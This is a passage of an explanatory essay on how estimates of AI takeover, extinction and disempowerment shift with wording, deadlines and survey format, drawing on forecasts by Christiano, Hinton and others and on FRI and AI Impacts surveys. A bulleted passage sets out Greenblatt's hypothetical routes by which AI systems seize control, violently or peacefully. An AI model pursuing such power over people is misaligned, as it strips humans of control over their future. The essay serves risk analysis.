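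The outcome had also changed. Christiano's September statement warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). The November definition does not explicitly require catastrophe or irreversibility. If Christiano thought some takeovers might be reversible, the broader wording could account for part of any increase in his probability. He seems to expect few reversible takeovers, so this effect is probably small.

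### How news reports changed the endpoint

Gibbs summarised the lecture as suggesting that AI may *try* to take over within three years. That is a broader outcome than a successful takeover, since people might defeat the attempt. Most other reports made the outcome narrower or worse. Wells's subtitle says that AI will probably kill most of us, although the passage he quotes says only that many deaths are reasonably likely if AI takes over. Christiano's September statement was about loss of control, but Chivers (2026) reported it under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

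Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, described the coin flip as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" and the one-year risk as a risk of "loss of control". Christiano might accept both paraphrases, since he thinks a takeover would be a disaster. But "loss of control" can include events that people later reverse, as it does in the EU Code's definition, so a reader could easily think the one-year figure covers them.

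The largest changes appear in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins moved the coin flip from the next three years to "the next year or so" and called the takeover "world-ending". He also attributed to Christiano an estimate of a 20% chance that within a year people would be unable to live normally because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. Dellinger, whose article Wilkins cites, attributes that estimate to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

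Shlegeris's 20% estimate covers a very broad outcome. His examples of collateral damage include releasing bioweapons and starting major wars, so the estimate would cover a year in which misaligned AI started a war but humans stayed in charge. It therefore can't be compared directly with Christiano's one-year takeover risk, even though both concern misaligned AI over the same period.

### Lists of p(doom)

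People interested in AI risk often ask one another for their "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI will lead to disaster. Lists of these numbers usually give one figure per person. A list that included Christiano's 46% would place it beside other people's figures for quite different outcomes.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) adds that his forecast covers the next decade. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton. He said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he put the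 risk of "the existential threat" at more than 50%.

| Forecaster | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | None given |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Maybe 20% | Death, enslavement or collateral damage ends normal life | One year |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
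| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Hinton, as advice to governments | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |

Hinton appears at both the top and the bottom of this table, but his estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone could think that AI will probably ruin humanity's future eventually but has only a 10% chance of killing everyone within 20 years. A list that included only one of his estimates would make him look like either one of the most worried people on it or one of the least, depending on which estimate it used.

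Christiano's 46% is more than four times Hubinger's minimum of 10%, partly because it includes outcomes that don't involve a takeover. A fifth of it comes from disasters such as war and a third from other ways of ruining the future. His closest figure to Hubinger's is the 20% for the death of most humans. If two-thirds of those futures ended in extinction, his probability of extinction would be about 13%, close to Hubinger's "more than 10%". Hubinger's figure might be well above 10%, and it covers the decade from 2026, while Christiano's covers the decade after powerful AI arrives.

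Forecasters can also disagree even when they give the same figure. Carlsmith and Hubinger both said "more than 10%", but Carlsmith's outcome includes futures in which people survive without power, and his deadline is about 34 years later than Hubinger's. If Carlsmith had shared Hubinger's estimate for extinction within ten years, his own estimate for all existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070 would probably have been much higher.

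Some statements that seem to belong on such a list are conditional or describe a smaller event. Bensinger and colleagues say that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. They could hold that view and still give a low p(doom) if they expected governments to stop anyone from building it. Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Humans might still control governments, armies and courts after that, so by Christiano's definition AI would not yet have taken over.

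## How do survey answers change when the outcome is defined differently?

Surveys can help show whether people who give different probabilities disagree about the future or only have different outcomes in mind. Organisers can ask the same people about several outcomes, or ask similar groups about one outcome in different words. Two research groups tried this in 2023.

### Sceptics and worried experts

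*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most of them researched AI safety or related subjects. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

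Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median forecast had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. They also asked about broader outcomes. One was the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. Another was AI causing at least one of three things: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

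| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Gap in percentage points | Concerned median ÷ sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the listed bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the listed bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

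The last row, where the two groups appear to nearly agree, differs from the first in both the outcome and the deadline. Comparing each with the third row separates the effects of these two changes. With the deadline fixed at 2100, the broader outcome multiplies the sceptics' figure by about 63 and the concerned group's by less than two. Extending the deadline to 1,000 years then multiplies the sceptics' figure by about four and barely changes the concerned group's.

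With the broader outcome, the ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 167 to under 5, but the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27. The percentage-point gap narrowed only when the deadline was later. The sceptics put 12% on one of these outcomes first happening between 2100 and 2200 and 20% on the eight centuries after that, while the concerned group put 3% and 1% on those periods. So the two groups roughly agree about the next thousand years but still disagree a great deal about this century, which matters more for decisions made now.

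The sceptics' three figures add up to almost 40%, although their median for the whole period was 30%. This can happen without any mistake, because a different person can be in the middle of the group on each question. Adding or subtracting these medians as if they came from one forecaster is therefore unreliable.

Some of the fall in the ratio probably comes from how the organisers chose the participants. They picked sceptics who had given AI extinction a probability below 1%, and people chosen for an extreme answer to one question usually give less extreme answers to others. People also tend to give an outcome a higher total probability when it is split into parts, as it was in the list of bad outcomes.

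An earlier tournament by the Institute, in 2022, gives a simpler comparison because the deadline was 2100 for both outcomes. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' figure for extinction was a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth. A headline that compared the experts' catastrophe figure with the superforecasters' extinction figure would make the experts look 32 times as worried, when they were about six times as worried about catastrophe and eight times as worried about extinction.

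### Rich people without power

In the 2023 project, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant that world output fell below $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its level at the time, or that the population fell below one million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

By this definition, permanent disempowerment is not a catastrophe if people stay numerous and the economy keeps working. In the invented slow case, people have lost all influence by 2095 but are rich and healthy, so it never counts as a catastrophe. The broader list of outcomes also excludes it, because nobody dies early and people may rate their lives highly. So neither the 20% nor the 40% measures how likely the concerned group thought an AI takeover was.

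Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project. One of them did so partly by moving probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", not because AI rule had come to seem less likely.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this objection in a comment on the Institute's summary of the project (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, 2024). He estimated that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He expects that, by default, the economy would grow enormously after a takeover and the AI systems would keep some people alive. A forecaster who shared his view and put the chance of such a catastrophe at 40% would have answered about 10%.

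Greenblatt described five kinds of takeover that the definition misses:

- AI systems seize the world violently and kill up to billions of people, but leave the survivors a tiny share of a vastly larger economy.
- AI systems gain control of a powerful country and gather influence through trade and diplomacy, without ever having a reason for mass killing.
- AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything.
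- AI systems keep people alive for purposes of their own and force them to do things they never agreed to.
- AI systems kill all but a few hundred thousand people, freeze some of them, and later restore a human population.

The last case falls outside the definition only because the population recovers within a million years. Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad the two peaceful cases are, since everyone alive could live a full life. He counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose most of its long-term potential.

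Josh Rosenberg, who led the project, replied that the organisers had first wanted something closer to Ord's definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Their concerned advisers also thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. That defence is reasonable, although nobody could check a condition that lasts a million years either. Rosenberg also pointed to the question about 60% of people dying. The concerned group's 32% suggests that its members expected AI disasters to be much deadlier than Greenblatt did, so it would be wrong to multiply their 20% by four.

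Greenblatt suggested testing instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He added the condition that people either did not intend these systems as their successors or were badly mistaken about what the systems would do. Without the words "in control", the test would also cover the idle system of 2043, which could kill everyone but governs nothing.

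### When would AI displace humans?

Only one question in the project was directly about power. Participants named the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Under the question's definition, AI would also have to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen.

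The typical concerned participant seems to have thought displacement was more likely than not by 2045, but gave existential catastrophe only a 20% chance by 2100. In many of the futures these participants expected, then, AI must have been deciding what happens while humanity neither dies out nor collapses.

However, displacement is broader than takeover, which has to happen against human wishes. Greenblatt asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers who served them well, gradually turning themselves into AI, or choosing AI successors with care. Rosenberg agreed that the survey question was "highly imperfect" and that it allowed for good outcomes people had chosen. The 2045 date is therefore when the group expected AI to be in charge, whether or not people had chosen that outcome.

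The wording alone can't explain the 400-year difference. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Some sceptics thought that people would still be needed for a long list of tasks, that robots would lag behind software, or that society would choose not to use such systems widely. Their expectations about speed warrant some doubt. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

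### Three wordings of one question

The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey later in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The survey used three wordings of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one wording, chosen at random.

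| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Limiting the question to 100 years lowered the mean only slightly and left the median at 5%, so most respondents either expected any disaster to come within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

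The second wording's median was twice as high as the first's, even though the outcome it describes can't be more likely. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have helped to cause it, so the second outcome is a special case of the first. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because given the spread of the answers, random assignment would produce a difference in means as large as 3.2 points less than one time in a hundred. The medians for these two wordings were also 5% and 10% in the smaller 2022 survey.

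Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave a higher average estimate, even though any flood caused by the earthquake would also count as a flood in the first question. Similarly, "future AI advances" could bring to mind better translation software, whereas "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" already describes how a disaster could begin.

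Some respondents may also have read the second wording as asking how likely extinction or disempowerment is if humans can't control AI. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that people will be unable to control AI, and a 25% chance that this inability would lead to extinction or disempowerment. She would answer 5% to the question as intended, but 25% on the conditional reading. The survey provides no way to tell which reading people used.

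The doubling of the median also exaggerates the effect. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

### Can such answers be treated as probabilities?

Since the groups of researchers differed only by chance, their answers can't all accurately reflect what AI researchers as a whole believe about the outcomes as worded. Taken literally, they would imply that the average researcher thinks a special case is more likely than the general one. No individual researcher contradicted herself, because each answered only one of the three questions.

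Another question in the survey gives stronger evidence, because the people who answered it also answered one of the three questions in the table. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. They gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", compared with averages of 14% to 19% for the questions in the table. An extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction or severe disempowerment, unless many respondents thought permanent disempowerment might not be so bad. A more likely explanation is that people give a disaster a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

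Other changes of wording had larger effects. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. In an extreme case they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they know the subject and are used to numbers.

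Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that framing the questions around extinction encourages alarm. This is a fair concern about the exact numbers, but the framing effect would have to be very large to explain why a majority of researchers gave at least 5% under every wording, and also on the question with five outcomes, which mentioned extinction only as an example. The safest reading is that the typical AI researcher in 2023 thought the danger was small but not negligible, and that a difference between 5% and 10% means very little.

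None of the three wordings separates extinction from disempowerment. A respondent who gave 10% might have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment without extinction, or the reverse. Later writers have sometimes left out disempowerment when citing the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes the 14.4% mean as an "extinction risk", though it also warns that estimates of doom use different definitions. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what disempowerment involves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

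### Surveys from 2026

The most recent expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey of the Institute's standing panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a much larger outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the experts' answers depended on how fast AI improves by 2030.

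| More than 10% of people die in an AI-related catastrophe | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With the deadline fixed at 2050, respondents judged the smaller event at least twelve times as likely as the catastrophe, even assuming rapid progress. Changing the assumed speed of progress made a fivefold difference. Neither outcome depends on who holds power. A blackout caused by faulty AI could count as the smaller event while people remained in complete control, and a takeover that killed nobody would count as neither.

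In earlier work, the Institute asked the panel's experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected it after criticism. The two are different, because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and still be nearly certain that most would choose another.

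Forecasts of extinction alone are lower than the panel's figure for rapid progress. In a later revision, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) applies the first AI Impacts wording to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer in November was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes reports of these surveys. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely of four causes. This doesn't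 give the probability of losing control, because people could lose control of AI and still survive with some of their power.

These 2026 surveys cover deaths, damage, or extinction and disempowerment combined. None gives separate probabilities for extinction, permanent disempowerment and loss of control, so the best available figures don't show how likely experts think it is that humans will survive but be disempowered.

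*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports much higher estimates from people at a Harvard University talk in March 2026 about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The survey used the first AI Impacts wording, for which AI researchers had given a median of 5%.

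Most of that difference probably comes from who took the surveys. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the 180 who came completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and say the audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. They also changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expected governments to intervene could answer 70% under that assumption and give a much lower figure without it.

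The answer format may also have affected the results. AI Impacts let researchers write any number, whereas the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", and the middle one, 40–60%, was labeled "roughly a coin flip". Anyone who thought the risk was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was one in 25. People who were unsure may have chosen the middle range.
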